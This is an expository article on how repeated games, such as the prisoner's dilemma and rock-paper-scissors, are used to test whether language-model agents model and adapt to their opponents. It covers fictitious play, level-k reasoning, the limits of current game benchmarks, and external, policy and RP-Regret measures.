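# Testing opponent modelling in language model agents with repeated games

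## Repeated games and opponent models

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times and remember how the earlier rounds went. Economists and biologists have long used such games to study trust, rivalry and retaliation. Computer scientists now use them to test AI agents, especially those that run on large language models. They want to know whether an agent adapts its play to the particular player it faces, and whether it does so by modelling that player, that is, by predicting what the other will do and perhaps working out why. The agent under test is the *focal agent*, and the other player is the *opponent*, whether a partner or a rival.

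This matters in practice because agents increasingly deal with the same counterpart repeatedly. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, points to agents that negotiate contracts, procure supplies and resolve disputes for people, and to emerging marketplaces with AI agents on both sides. A purchasing agent that meets the same supplier every week can learn whether the supplier's first price is ever final, and the supplier's agent can learn about the buyer too.

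### Games, strategies and equilibria

The single game that the players repeat is the *stage game*. Two stage games will do for now. In rock-paper-scissors a win pays 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so whatever one player gains the other loses; game theorists call such a game zero-sum. In the prisoner's dilemma each player either cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. The focal agent's payoff comes first in each cell:

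| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Focal agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Focal agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The *history* is the record of both players' past actions and payoffs that a player has before its next move. A *strategy* is a rule that gives a probability for each action after every possible history. Two examples are "always defect" and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a player could face 349,525 different histories when choosing a move. A strategy must cover all of them, but a single game passes through only ten. Anyone trying to learn an opponent's strategy by watching it play therefore has to assume a good deal about what kind of strategy it is.

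A *best response* is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent strategy. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the best response is always to defect, which earns 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. Over many rounds, the best response depends on the opponent. Against tit-for-tat over ten rounds, it is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. This earns 32 points, while constant defection earns 14, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the best response is to defect throughout, which earns 50. An agent that mistakes either of these opponents for the other, and plays accordingly, earns 18 points fewer than it could have.

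Two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player a payoff of 1, even though mutual cooperation would give each 3. In one round of rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability one third, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.

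A player's *maximin payoff* is the highest expected payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. Each of the player's strategies has a worst-case expected payoff, and the maximin payoff is the highest of these. If U(s, t) is the player's expected payoff when it uses s and the opponent uses t, the maximin payoff is the maximum over s of the minimum over t of U(s, t). Uniform random play secures the maximin payoff of 0 per round in rock-paper-scissors, and defection secures the maximin payoff of 1 per round in the prisoner's dilemma. Powers and Shoham, who proposed criteria for learning in repeated games, also call it the security level payoff.

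However, a safe strategy can miss higher payoffs. If an opponent plays rock every time, uniform random play still earns 0 on average, while paper earns 1 in every round. Earning more than the equilibrium payoff by using a regularity in the opponent's play is called *exploitation*, and an agent can exploit an opponent on purpose only if it has noticed the regularity.

### How a language model plays

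A language model takes a text prompt and returns text, so an experimenter who wants it to play a game has to put the whole game into words. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) turn the payoff table into sentences that state what each player wins for each pair of choices. Each round, they send the model a prompt containing these rules, the history so far and a question ("Which Option do you choose"). They then add both players' answers and scores to the history for the next prompt, and continue for ten rounds.

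Affonso follows the same design, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given above. His example prompt, for round 7 of 10, contains the rules and the six past rounds. Both players cooperated in the first four rounds, and in the last two the focal agent cooperated while the opponent defected. The prompt labels the options with neutral letters such as J and F and never uses the words "cooperate" and "defect", because the prisoner's dilemma appears many times in a model's training text and the model might react to the familiar names instead of the payoffs. Affonso draws one of six letter pairs for each game and shuffles the order of the options in every round.

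The opponent may be a second language model, a person or a short program. Using a program has a large advantage because the experimenter knows the opponent's strategy exactly and can work out the best response to it. Affonso's scripted opponents for the prisoner's dilemma include tit-for-tat, constant defection and grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the game.

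The model's weights, the numerical settings it acquired in training, do not change between rounds. In round 7, the model has access to round 3 only if the prompt includes it. Any change in its play that depends on the opponent's earlier moves must therefore come from the text of the prompt. This is called *in-context adaptation*.

The experimenter decides what the player remembers, and this choice varies between studies. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the player sees only the most recent rounds, and the experimenters set how many. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), one version of the prompt contains the history with "the SAME other player", while another includes a warning that the opponent will change from round to round and omits any opponent-specific history. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026),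 the model writes down a private strategy before the first round and is never shown it again, so if its later moves fit that strategy, memory of the declaration cannot be the reason. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), a study of games in which players announce their moves beforehand, the agents receive their own assessments of each player from the previous round instead of the raw record, such as a trust score of 2 out of 5 for a player that announced one action and took another.

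The prompt also determines what the player knows about when the game will end. Akata and colleagues announce ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who knows which round is last has no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the start. *The Memory Curse* instead gives a 99% chance of another round after each one, which implies an average of 100 rounds. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* uses a 70% chance, which implies an average of just over three rounds and leaves little time to learn about the other player.

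A reinforcement-learning agent adapts by trial and error, as a training algorithm adjusts its weights to make actions that brought high rewards more likely. If it plays thousands of games against an opponent that favours rock, its weights shift towards playing paper, and it brings those altered weights to the next opponent. A language model with fixed weights starts each new game with the same weights and an empty history. The reinforcement learner need not represent its opponent. In the simplest method, independent learning, each agent runs an algorithm designed for a single agent and treats its opponent as part of the environment. Herrmann and Abel (2025) write in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that these agents "do not explicitly consider or represent each other".

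### What an opponent model predicts

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), the standard survey of the subject, defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the observed history and returns a prediction of some property of that agent. This definition covers both a table of counts and an elaborate theory of the other player's mind, and the model can be in a program's memory, a written note or the internal activity of a neural network. The name "opponent modelling" stuck because much of the early work dealt with chess and other competitive games.

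Tit-for-tat adapts to its opponent in every round by copying the opponent's previous move, without predicting anything. Adaptation alone therefore doesn't prove that an agent has an opponent model.

Albrecht and Stone sort opponent modelling methods largely by what the model predicts. Affonso's six-round record can illustrate these methods. In it, the focal agent cooperated throughout, while the opponent cooperated four times and then defected twice.

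The most direct target for prediction is the opponent's *next action*. The opponent cooperated in four of six rounds, so a plain count gives a two-thirds chance of cooperation in round 7. A count restricted to rounds that followed the opponent's own defections predicts another defection, based on one observation.

A model can instead predict the opponent's *type*, meaning which strategy from a list of candidates the opponent is using. The record rules out tit-for-tat and grim trigger, because neither would defect against a player that had never defected. Suppose the list also includes a player that cooperates for four rounds and then defects for good, and one that tosses a fair coin each round. The first would produce this record with certainty, the second with probability 1/64. If both seemed equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule now gives the first a probability of 64/65, or about 98%.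 Reasoning about types is attractive mainly because it can narrow down the candidates this quickly, here in six rounds. But it can fail if the opponent's true type is not on the list. If the opponent is in fact repeating a cycle of four cooperations and two defections, it will cooperate next, even though the calculation makes defection almost certain. Albrecht and Stone warn that one cannot tell from the probabilities alone that the true type is missing.

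A *label*, such as "aggressive" or "defensive", is a looser description of an agent than a type, and another agent can attach a ready-made counter-strategy to it. Albrecht and Stone place much of the research on trust between agents in this category. The trust scores in *When Agents Lie* also belong here, though they are written in plain English.

Other methods try to infer the opponent's *goals and plans*. An opponent that wants as many points as possible and one that wants to finish ahead of the focal agent may both defect in round 5, but an offer of lasting cooperation should appeal only to the first. Knowing the goal helps in situations that have not yet occurred in the game, for which counts of past moves provide no data. These methods require an extra assumption, usually that the opponent pursues its goal rationally.

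Finally, a model can include the opponent's *beliefs*, including its beliefs about the focal agent. For example, the opponent may have defected because it expected the focal agent to defect soon. Beliefs about beliefs can nest without limit, so practical methods stop at some fixed depth.

### Fictitious play

The simplest opponent model in common use is *fictitious play*, which George W. Brown introduced in 1951. A player assumes that the opponent will choose each action with a probability equal to the share of past rounds in which it chose that action. The player then picks the action with the highest expected payoff against those probabilities.

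Here are five rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors. The focal agent starts with equal probabilities and breaks ties in favour of rock.

| Round | Opponent's past rocks, papers, scissors | Expected payoff of rock, paper, scissors | Focal agent | Opponent | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Rock | Rock | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | Paper | Paper | 0 |
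| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | −½, ½, 0 | Paper | Scissors | −1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Rock | Rock | 0 |
| 5 | 2, 1, 1 | 0, ¼, −¼ | Paper | Paper | 0 |

In round 3, for instance, the counts give rock and paper a probability of one half each. Paper has the highest expected payoff, ½, because it would beat rock and draw with paper, but the opponent plays scissors, which beats paper.

The focal agent draws two rounds and loses one in every cycle, and this continues indefinitely even though the opponent is easy to predict. The agent's counts correctly approach one third for each action, but they don't record the order in which the opponent plays them. Fictitious play suits an opponent that draws its moves from fixed odds, because the counts then approach those odds and the best response to them is the right one. It is also useful in theory, because when both players follow it in a two-player zero-sum game,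 the frequencies of their actions approach an equilibrium.

The focal agent can fix this by keeping separate counts for separate circumstances. If it counts what the opponent does after rock, after paper and after scissors, it has seen each transition once by the end of round 4 and can win every round from the fifth on. But each added circumstance leaves fewer observations for each set of counts. A round has nine possible outcomes, so a model based on the last two rounds needs 81 sets of counts, and one based on the last five needs 59,049. According to Albrecht and Stone, predictions are unreliable when the model uses too little of the history, and learning is slow when it uses too much.

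### Levels of reasoning

Fictitious play assumes that the opponent chooses moves with fixed probabilities. But the opponent may also be predicting the player's moves, and *level-k reasoning* is a simple way to describe how many steps of prediction each player makes. A level-0 player does not model the other player. A level-1 player assumes that its opponent is level 0 and plays the best response, a level-2 player does the same for level 1, and so on.

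Suppose a level-0 player picks rock out of habit. A level-1 player expects rock and plays paper, and a level-2 player expects paper and plays scissors. The level-1 and level-2 players each assume that they think exactly one step further than their opponent. If that assumption is wrong, they can lose, as when a level-2 player chooses scissors against a level-0 player who plays rock.

Albrecht and Stone also describe a version in which a player assigns probabilities to all the levels below its own. Let q be the probability that the opponent is at level 0 and plays rock; otherwise it is at level 1 and plays paper. The expected payoff is q for paper and 1 − 2q for scissors. Scissors is better only when q is below one third, so a player capable of level-2 reasoning should often play paper, the level-1 move.

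The same levels apply to rules for learning from the history of a repeated game. Fictitious play is a level-1 method because its user models an opponent that does not model anyone. A fictitious player chooses each move using counts of its opponent's past moves, so a level-2 opponent can keep the same counts and predict its next move. If the level-2 player also knows how the fictitious player breaks ties between equally good moves, it wins every round.

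However, a player's depth of reasoning is hard to infer from its actions. A level-3 player plays rock because it expects scissors, but the level-0 player, which does not think about its opponent at all, also plays rock.

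## What repeated play shows that a single game cannot

Further rounds can distinguish a level-0 player that plays rock out of habit from a level-3 player that chooses rock by reasoning about its opponent. If the opponent plays paper five times in a row, the level-0 player keeps playing rock, while a player that models its opponent has good reason to switch to scissors.

### The argument for repetition

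A strategy σ gives the focal agent a probability σ(a | h) of choosing action a after history h. In a one-shot test, the players have no earlier moves to respond to, so the history is empty. An experimenter who runs the test 10,000 times gets a very precise estimate of the agent's choice after an empty history, but learns nothing about its choice after any other history.

An agent adapts if its play depends on what this opponent has done. If σ(a | h) is the probability that the agent plays action a after history h, then it adapts when σ(a | h) differs from σ(a | h′) for two histories of equal length that contain different moves by the opponent. The lengths must be equal because an agent might play differently in round 50 than in round 5 whoever it faces. A one-shot test cannot detect adaptation because the opponent has made no earlier moves.

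Two agents can be indistinguishable in any number of one-round games and still play in opposite ways in a repeated game. Suppose both choose at random in the first round of rock-paper-scissors. From round 2 on, one plays the action that beats the opponent's most frequent move so far, and the other plays the action that loses to it. Against an opponent that mostly plays scissors, the first agent settles on rock and the second on paper.

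A player can also model its opponent in a single game, up to a point. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, used a two-player game in which one of the opponent's actions gives the opponent a higher payoff whatever the agent being tested does, so the payoff table is enough to predict the opponent's move. Given only the table, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, chose its own best action in at most 10% of trials. When the researchers first asked it to predict the opponent's move, it predicted correctly at least 95% of the time but chose its best action in only 60% to 75% of trials. When they told it the opponent's move, it always chose correctly. This experiment measures opponent modelling, but the right prediction is the same for every sensible player with those payoffs, so the agent doesn't need to learn anything about this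 particular opponent.

Experimenters can also write a history of play into a single prompt and ask for one move. This fixed-history test measures adaptation, and every agent can face exactly the same history. However, it leaves out the effect of the agent's own moves on what the opponent does next, which only live play includes. For this reason, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) run both kinds of test in *Beyond Successful Play*.

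### Learning about a lopsided opponent

R226BOT is a rock-paper-scissors program that plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%, regardless of what happened before. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) includes it in a pool of 43 programs from contests of the early 2000s. Matches in those contests lasted 1,000 rounds, and each program had the full record of the current match but no other clue to its opponent's identity.

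Against this opponent, rock wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%, for an expected payoff of 0.4. The expected payoff is −0.4 for paper and 0 for scissors, so a player that chooses uniformly at random expects 0 per round. A player that learns to play rock expects about 400 points over 1,000 rounds. Luck could not explain a total that high, since chance typically moves a random player's total by only about 26 points.

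How soon could a player know? One measure is the likelihood ratio, which states how many times more probable the record is if the opponent plays 20/20/60 than if it plays uniformly. Each scissors multiplies the ratio by 0.6 ÷ ⅓ = 1.8, and each rock or paper multiplies it by 0.2 ÷ ⅓ = 0.6. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so that a scissors adds 0.588 and any other move subtracts 0.511. The average gain per round is

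0.6 × 0.588 − 0.4 × 0.511 ≈ 0.15,

measured in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A ratio of 20 requires ln 20, or about 3 nats, and hence about 20 rounds. A typical record of 20 rounds, with 12 scissors and 8 other moves, gives a ratio of 19.4. This is only typical. By round 20 the ratio has reached 20 in about 42% of matches, those with at least 13 scissors.

The calculation makes learning look easier than it is, because it compares only two hypotheses and one of them is exactly right. A real player must also consider that the opponent might favour rock, run through a cycle or copy its last move. But a player doesn't need to reach a ratio of 20 before acting. Every action earns 0 on average against a uniform opponent, so a player that tries rock after seeing a few scissors gives up nothing if the opponent is uniform.

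Even a very cautious player does well in a long match. If it plays at random for 20 rounds and rock for the remaining 980, its expected score is 392 points. In a ten-round match, the same player's expected score would be 0, and it would look exactly like a player that cannot learn.

### Many games, no memory

Benchmarks that rank language models by their results in games often use thousands of matches, usually to average out luck. A single hand of poker, for example, depends heavily on the cards. But if a model starts each match with no record of the earlier ones, it cannot use them to learn about its opponent.

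Game benchmarks for language models vary in format. *GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests models on ten games, against each other and against conventional programs. *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an online platform where models and people play each other. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a series of tournaments by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions.

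| Benchmark and game | Amount of play | Past play in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GTBench, nine games such as Connect Four and Kuhn poker | 50 matches per pairing | At most the current match |
| GTBench, iterated prisoner's dilemma | 50 matches per pairing | All earlier rounds of the match |
| TextArena, more than 57 games | Open-ended | The current game |
| Game Arena, chess | 40 games per pair | The current game |
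| Game Arena, Werewolf | About 31,500 games in total | The current game |
| Game Arena, poker | 20,000 hands per pair | Up to 99 earlier hands against the same opponent |

In GTBench, GPT-4 did better than a search program at Kuhn poker, a form of poker with three cards. GPT-4 may have played well in general, but its prompt contained only its own card and the moves of the current match, so it could not find out how often the program bluffed.

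The iterated prisoner's dilemma is the exception because its prompt lists both players' decisions in every earlier round. Duan and colleagues also ran a version in which each round stood alone. The players' combined payoff improved over the rounds only in the version with a history, and the researchers conclude that the models used the history to adjust their play. The comparison is good because it varies memory while keeping the stage game the same. But the opponent was also a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, so the comparison doesn't show whose play changed. It also doesn't rule out that mentioning a shared past made the models more cooperative, whatever happened in that past.

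One of GTBench's scores for this game doesn't account for the repetition. It adds up what the player lost in each round by not choosing the better action for that round alone. Defection is always the better action in a single round, so an agent that always defects gets a perfect score without using the history. CodeLlama, an open model trained on code, beat GPT-4 on this measure because it defected more.

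TextArena gives each model a skill rating and updates it after every match. The rating summarises results against many opponents and combines all human players into a single entry called "Humanity", so it cannot show whether a model did better against someone it had met before. The platform also publishes an "adaptability" score, which Guertler and colleagues compute as a weighted average of a model's results in games they labelled as requiring adaptability. These include the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but also a spelling contest and Hangman, which is single-player in this collection, so a model could raise its score with a better vocabulary, without adapting to an opponent. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a competition built on TextArena, uses the same matchmaking and rating system, so its ratings have the same limitation.

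Poker in Game Arena comes closest to a test of adaptation, and its designers intended it as one. Two models play 20,000 hands against each other, divided into 200 episodes of 100 hands. The prompt contains every earlier hand in the episode, and both players' private cards become visible after each hand, even if a player folded. This rule makes an opponent's habits much easier to learn than in ordinary poker, where a successful bluff usually stays hidden. The designers instruct the model to play a theoretically sound strategy by default and to depart from it to exploit the opponent's tendencies.

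The published ranking, however, averages over all the hands in an episode. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger forced bet), while GPT-5 mini lost 94.9. These averages combine general poker skill with whatever the models learned about each other. Comparing the first ten hands of each episode with the last ten would only partly separate the two, because one player's gain is the other's loss, so winnings stay flat if both players adapt equally well.

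xAI's Grok 4 illustrates the difficulty. It came third overall but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. When the other player opened with a raise, Grok 4 re-raised 57% of the time, far more often than any other model. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write that this worked mainly by exploiting weaker opponents. But a model that re-raised everybody at the same rate would also win most from the weakest players. To tell whether Grok 4 adapted, one would have to check whether its re-raise rate differed between opponents and changed during an episode.

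Even if a model played differently against different opponents in the first few hands, the reason would be ambiguous. The sample hand in the report lists the players as "GPT-5 mini" and "Claude Sonnet 4.5". A model shown such names could use information about the other model from its training before it has observed any moves.

### Controls for a rising payoff

Suppose an agent earns nothing in its first 100 rounds against R226BOT and 0.4 per round in its last 100. It may have learned that this opponent favours scissors, or it may tend to drift towards rock in any long match. Against an opponent that changes its play, the agent's payoff could rise even if the agent did nothing new.

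Alternatively, the agent may have repeated whichever action had produced good payoffs. This is adaptation, since the payoffs depend on the opponent's moves, but the agent isn't predicting the opponent. Xie and colleagues make the same point about their own game, in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match. A model can get a good payoff in that game by using simple regularities in actions or rewards, without inferring what the opponent believes.

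The simplest control is an opponent that plays uniformly at random. No strategy can earn more than 0 on average against it, so a steady gain points to luck or a fault in the experiment. If the agent also ends up on rock in match after match against this opponent, its preference for rock against R226BOT is weak evidence of opponent modelling. Some apparent gain is normal. The most successful of the 43 programs beat a uniform player by 9.3 points per match, although the expected margin is 0. Lanctot and colleagues attribute this to picking the highest of many noisy estimates and to using deterministic random-number generators.

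Swapping the opponent mid-match tests whether the agent adapts to its opponent. Suppose that after 500 rounds R226BOT is replaced, without notice, by an opponent that plays paper 60% of the time and rock and scissors 20% each. Rock now earns an average of −0.4 points per round and scissors 0.4. An agent that always favours rock keeps losing, while one that adapts recovers. How quickly it recovers depends on how it weights past rounds. Fictitious play, which weights them all equally, needs about 250 more rounds before its counts favour scissors, and loses about 100 points over those rounds. An agent that gives recent rounds more weight switches earlier. Experimenters make similar switches in games of cooperation.

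Changing the history an agent sees shows which information it uses. The experimenter can shuffle the past rounds and check whether the agent's next choice gets worse. It should get worse against an opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors, because the order of that opponent's moves is all there is to learn. Shuffling should make no difference against R226BOT, since the order of its moves carries no information, so the better control there is to insert the record of a match against a different opponent.

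It is important to check whether information about an opponent makes a model's forecasts more accurate, as well as whether it changes the model's actions. Xie and colleagues gave a model they had trained by reinforcement learning either the opponent's true beliefs or shuffled ones. Some of its actions changed, but its forecasts were not clearly better with the true beliefs.

An experimenter can use a program that knows the opponent's rule to measure how much the agent could have gained. Against R226BOT, this program plays rock from the first round and expects 0.4 per round, so an agent that earns 0.1 has missed three quarters of the available gain. To find out why, the experimenter can tell the agent the rule. If the agent then plays rock, it had trouble inferring the rule, but if it still plays at random, it has trouble acting on it. Fan and colleagues separated these two problems in a single-game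 experiment by telling GPT-4 the opponent's move.

Xie and colleagues compare each model's forecasts with two simple baselines, the opponent's past action frequencies and a constant forecast of 50%. If a model's forecasts are no better than those based on past frequencies, they provide no evidence that the model has learned more about the opponent than how often it chose each action.

### A ten-round test from 2023

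Fan and colleagues also ran one of the early tests of language models in repeated rock-paper-scissors, with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each match lasted ten rounds, and they repeated each condition ten times. A win scored 2 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0, so random play averaged 1 point per round.

| Opponent | Result |
|---|---|
| Always plays the same action | GPT-3 close to chance; GPT-3.5 above chance and improving; GPT-4 consistently right after about three rounds |
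| Alternates between two actions, or cycles through three | GPT-4 clearly improved; GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 picked up parts of the pattern but did not choose the right actions |
| Copies the model's previous action, or plays the action that beats it | GPT-4 slightly ahead of the others; all three weak |
| Favours one action with odds of 70/15/15 | All three close to chance |

GPT-4's success against the constant opponent is weaker evidence of opponent modelling than it seems. A player that repeats a winning action and otherwise tries another will find the right one within three rounds, without predicting anything. Alternating opponents are a similarly flawed test. If the opponent switches between rock and paper, a player can average 1.5 per round by always choosing paper.

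The three-action cycle is a much better test, because every fixed choice earns only 1. In these matches, GPT-4 described the opponent's pattern and grew more confident as the match went on. GPT-3.5 correctly identified the cycle but then concluded that the opponent followed no particular pattern.

Ten rounds were enough to identify the copying opponent. Once it has repeated the model's last move three times in a row, the likelihood ratio against uniform play is already 27, so the models had ample evidence and mostly failed to use it. The 70/15/15 opponent provides only about 0.28 nats of evidence per round, so the nine rounds a player sees before the last move give a typical ratio of about 12. A player that waited for a ratio of 20 would usually have run out of rounds.

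A player that counted moves, however, would have profited almost at once. After one observation, playing the move that beats the opponent's last one already earns an average of 1.3 per round, compared with 1.55 for a player that knew the odds. The poor results therefore show that the three models failed to count or failed to act on their counts, but not whether they would have learned over 50 or 1,000 rounds. R226BOT would have been harder still, because nine rounds against it typically give a ratio of less than 4.

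## Standards for playing well against an opponent that reacts

R226BOT, the rock-paper-scissors program that mostly plays scissors, is easy to use in a test because its moves don't depend on the focal agent's. An experimenter can work out from the record of a match what any other sequence of moves would have earned. This does not work with tit-for-tat, because its moves would have changed if the focal agent had played differently. Researchers have proposed several standards for play against opponents that react, and even in simple cases these standards can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

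### Regret with the opponent's moves held fixed

The usual standard in learning theory is *external regret*, the payoff an agent lost compared with the best single action, holding the opponent's actual moves fixed. If the agent plays aₜ and the opponent bₜ in round t, and u is the agent's payoff, its external regret is

max over a of Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ),

where both sums run over all rounds. A "no-regret" algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that regret per round approaches zero. This makes sense for R226BOT. Over 1,000 rounds, a player that chooses at random has an external regret of about 400 points, which is what it could have gained by playing rock.

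Suppose the focal agent always defects against tit-for-tat in a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Tit-for-tat cooperates once and then defects 99 times, so the agent earns 5 + 99 = 104 points. Constant cooperation would have earned 3 points against those same 100 moves, so defection is the best single action and the agent's external regret is zero.

However, an agent that always cooperates earns 300 points, because tit-for-tat then cooperates too. Its external regret is 200, because always defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500. External regret therefore rates this agent as worse than the one that earned 104 points, which had zero regret.

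Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) explain in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that external regret compares what the player earned with what it would have earned by making other moves while the opponent still reacted to the original ones, which is impossible. An algorithm can therefore lower its regret either by earning more or by making the alternatives earn less, which they describe as "learning how to make its competitors look bad". Constant defection makes cooperation look bad in this way, because it provokes tit-for-tat into defecting, and cooperation then earns nothing. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) note in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* that a no-regret requirement dictates constant defection in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

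### Counting the opponent's reaction

*Policy regret* is how much more an agent would have earned with another strategy, given how the opponent would have reacted to that strategy. The basic version by Arora and colleagues compares the agent only with strategies that repeat one action throughout. Against tit-for-tat, the better of these is constant cooperation, which earns 300. The agent that always cooperates therefore has no policy regret, while the agent that always defects earns 104 and has a policy regret of 300 − 104 = 196.

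An experimenter with a scripted opponent can compute policy regret by running the alternative actions against it, but a learner has only one match and sees only the reactions to the moves it makes. No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose the learner chooses a certain action in round 1 with probability p > 0, and the opponent gives it 0 points in every later round if it does and 1 point if it doesn't. The learner then averages p points less per round than a player that repeats a different action. Its external regret is zero, because its actions after round 1 don't affect its score.

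The problem becomes manageable if the opponent reacts only to the player's last few moves. The player can then try each action for a block of rounds. Suppose it plays blocks of ten rounds against tit-for-tat, which looks back one round. A block of cooperation scores 30 points after another block of cooperation and 27 after a block of defection. A block of defection scores 14 after cooperation and 10 after defection. Cooperation therefore scores higher in every case. If the player judged each round separately, defection would score higher, with 5 against 3 after cooperation and 1 against 0 after defection.

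Arora and colleagues prove that any no-regret algorithm, when run in blocks longer than the opponent's memory, has policy regret that also grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For a player with a fixed list of actions, the bound grows as T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. If a match is eight times as long, the bound is four times as large in total and half as large per round.

An agent often cannot keep both external regret and policy regret low. Against tit-for-tat, every cooperative move adds 1 or 2 points to external regret, so an agent with low external regret must defect almost all the time, which gives it high policy regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that such conflicts can be unavoidable, but that they disappear when both players use *stable* no-regret algorithms. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's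 last few moves barely alters its play. Several standard learning algorithms are stable, but tit-for-tat is not, since its next move depends entirely on the other player's last one.

More recent theory covers games in which the players see only part of the situation. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) gives an algorithm whose policy regret grows as √T in these games, and proves that no algorithm can achieve a slower rate. The algorithm estimates how the game works and how the opponent responds, then keeps one policy for a stretch of rounds unless new data contradict those estimates. The guarantee allows the opponent to respond to the learner's last few policies, but requires that a tiny change in policy not cause a large change in response.

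### RP-Regret

Constant actions are weak alternatives. The best response to tit-for-tat over 100 rounds is to cooperate 99 times and then defect, which earns 302 points. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, propose a measure that allows for such strategies, called Repeated Policy Regret or *RP-Regret*. Let J(s, o) be the agent's expected total payoff when it uses the sequence of strategies s, one for each round, and the opponent uses the sequence o. Then

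RP-Regret = max over s′ in C of J(s′, o) − J(s, o),

where C is the set of permitted alternatives. The formula holds the opponent's strategies fixed, meaning the rules by which it reacts, and lets its moves change. The alternatives may also react to the history and change over time.

| Focal agent against tit-for-tat, 100 rounds | Payoff | External regret | Policy regret | RP-Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
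| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 | 198 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 | 2 |
| Cooperates 99 times, then defects | 302 | 198 | −2 | 0 |

Only RP-Regret ranks the three agents by what they earned and gives the best response a regret of zero. The agent that always cooperates has a regret of 2 points however long the game is, because it could have earned more only by defecting in the last round.

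RP-Regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds only under certain conditions, including limits on how much the alternatives can change and remember. Suppose the agent must guess each round whether the opponent will show heads or tails. For any agent, there is a sequence of heads and tails that it would guess correctly no more than half the time on average. An alternative that could change freely from round to round would guess the whole sequence correctly, so the agent's regret would grow by at least half a point per round. Liu and colleagues therefore require that the alternative's total change over the match grow more slowly than the number of rounds. They also require its memory to be imperfect. With perfect memory, the length of the history would reveal the current round, so a single unchanging strategy could contain the right guess for each round.

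The opponent's memory must be imperfect too, and limiting how far back it looks is not enough. Grim trigger, which defects forever after one defection, only needs to look back one round. It cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round, so once the other player defects, grim trigger's own last defection is enough to keep it defecting. Liu and colleagues use a similar opponent in their proof. It chooses to cooperate or defect after seeing the agent's first move, then repeats its own last action in every later round.

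Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of earlier rounds fades exponentially. If two histories share their last L rounds, the probability of any action after one history must be at least 1 − γ^(L+1) times its probability after the other, for some constant γ below 1. When L = 0, an action that is possible after one history must be possible after every other. Tit-for-tat, their motivating example, violates this condition. A noisy version that plays the opposite of its intended move 10% of the time satisfies it with γ = 8/9.

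Even under these conditions, RP-Regret is hard to minimise. The payoff in round 10 depends on the product of the strategies' probabilities in all the rounds up to then, so a method that makes small improvements can get stuck far from the best solution. Liu and colleagues offer three algorithms:

| Algorithm | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation oracle | Assumes a subroutine that solves the hard optimisation problem outright | May be impossible to run in practice |
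| Local RP-Regret | Considers changes to the strategy in one round at a time, which makes the problem simple enough for small improvements to work | With two players, requires γ of at most 1/8 |
| Markov game | Treats the last few rounds as the state of the game and optimises how often each state and action occur together | Opponent must change its strategy slowly and give every action some minimum probability |

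With a γ of 1/8, the history can change the probability of any action by a factor of at most 8/7, so the local algorithm's guarantee covers only opponents that hardly react. The Markov game algorithm can handle the noisy tit-for-tat, but after each round it uses the opponent's probabilities for every possible recent history, while a player in a real match sees a single move. It therefore doesn't solve the problem of inferring an opponent's strategy from its behaviour.

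RP-Regret is also linked to *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's after every possible history, including those that never occur. Liu and colleagues prove that if all players keep their RP-Regret low over a long stretch of rounds, then repeating the strategies from that stretch forever gives an approximate subgame perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. It is approximate because a player could still gain slightly by deviating, and the proof covers only deviations that change slowly over time.

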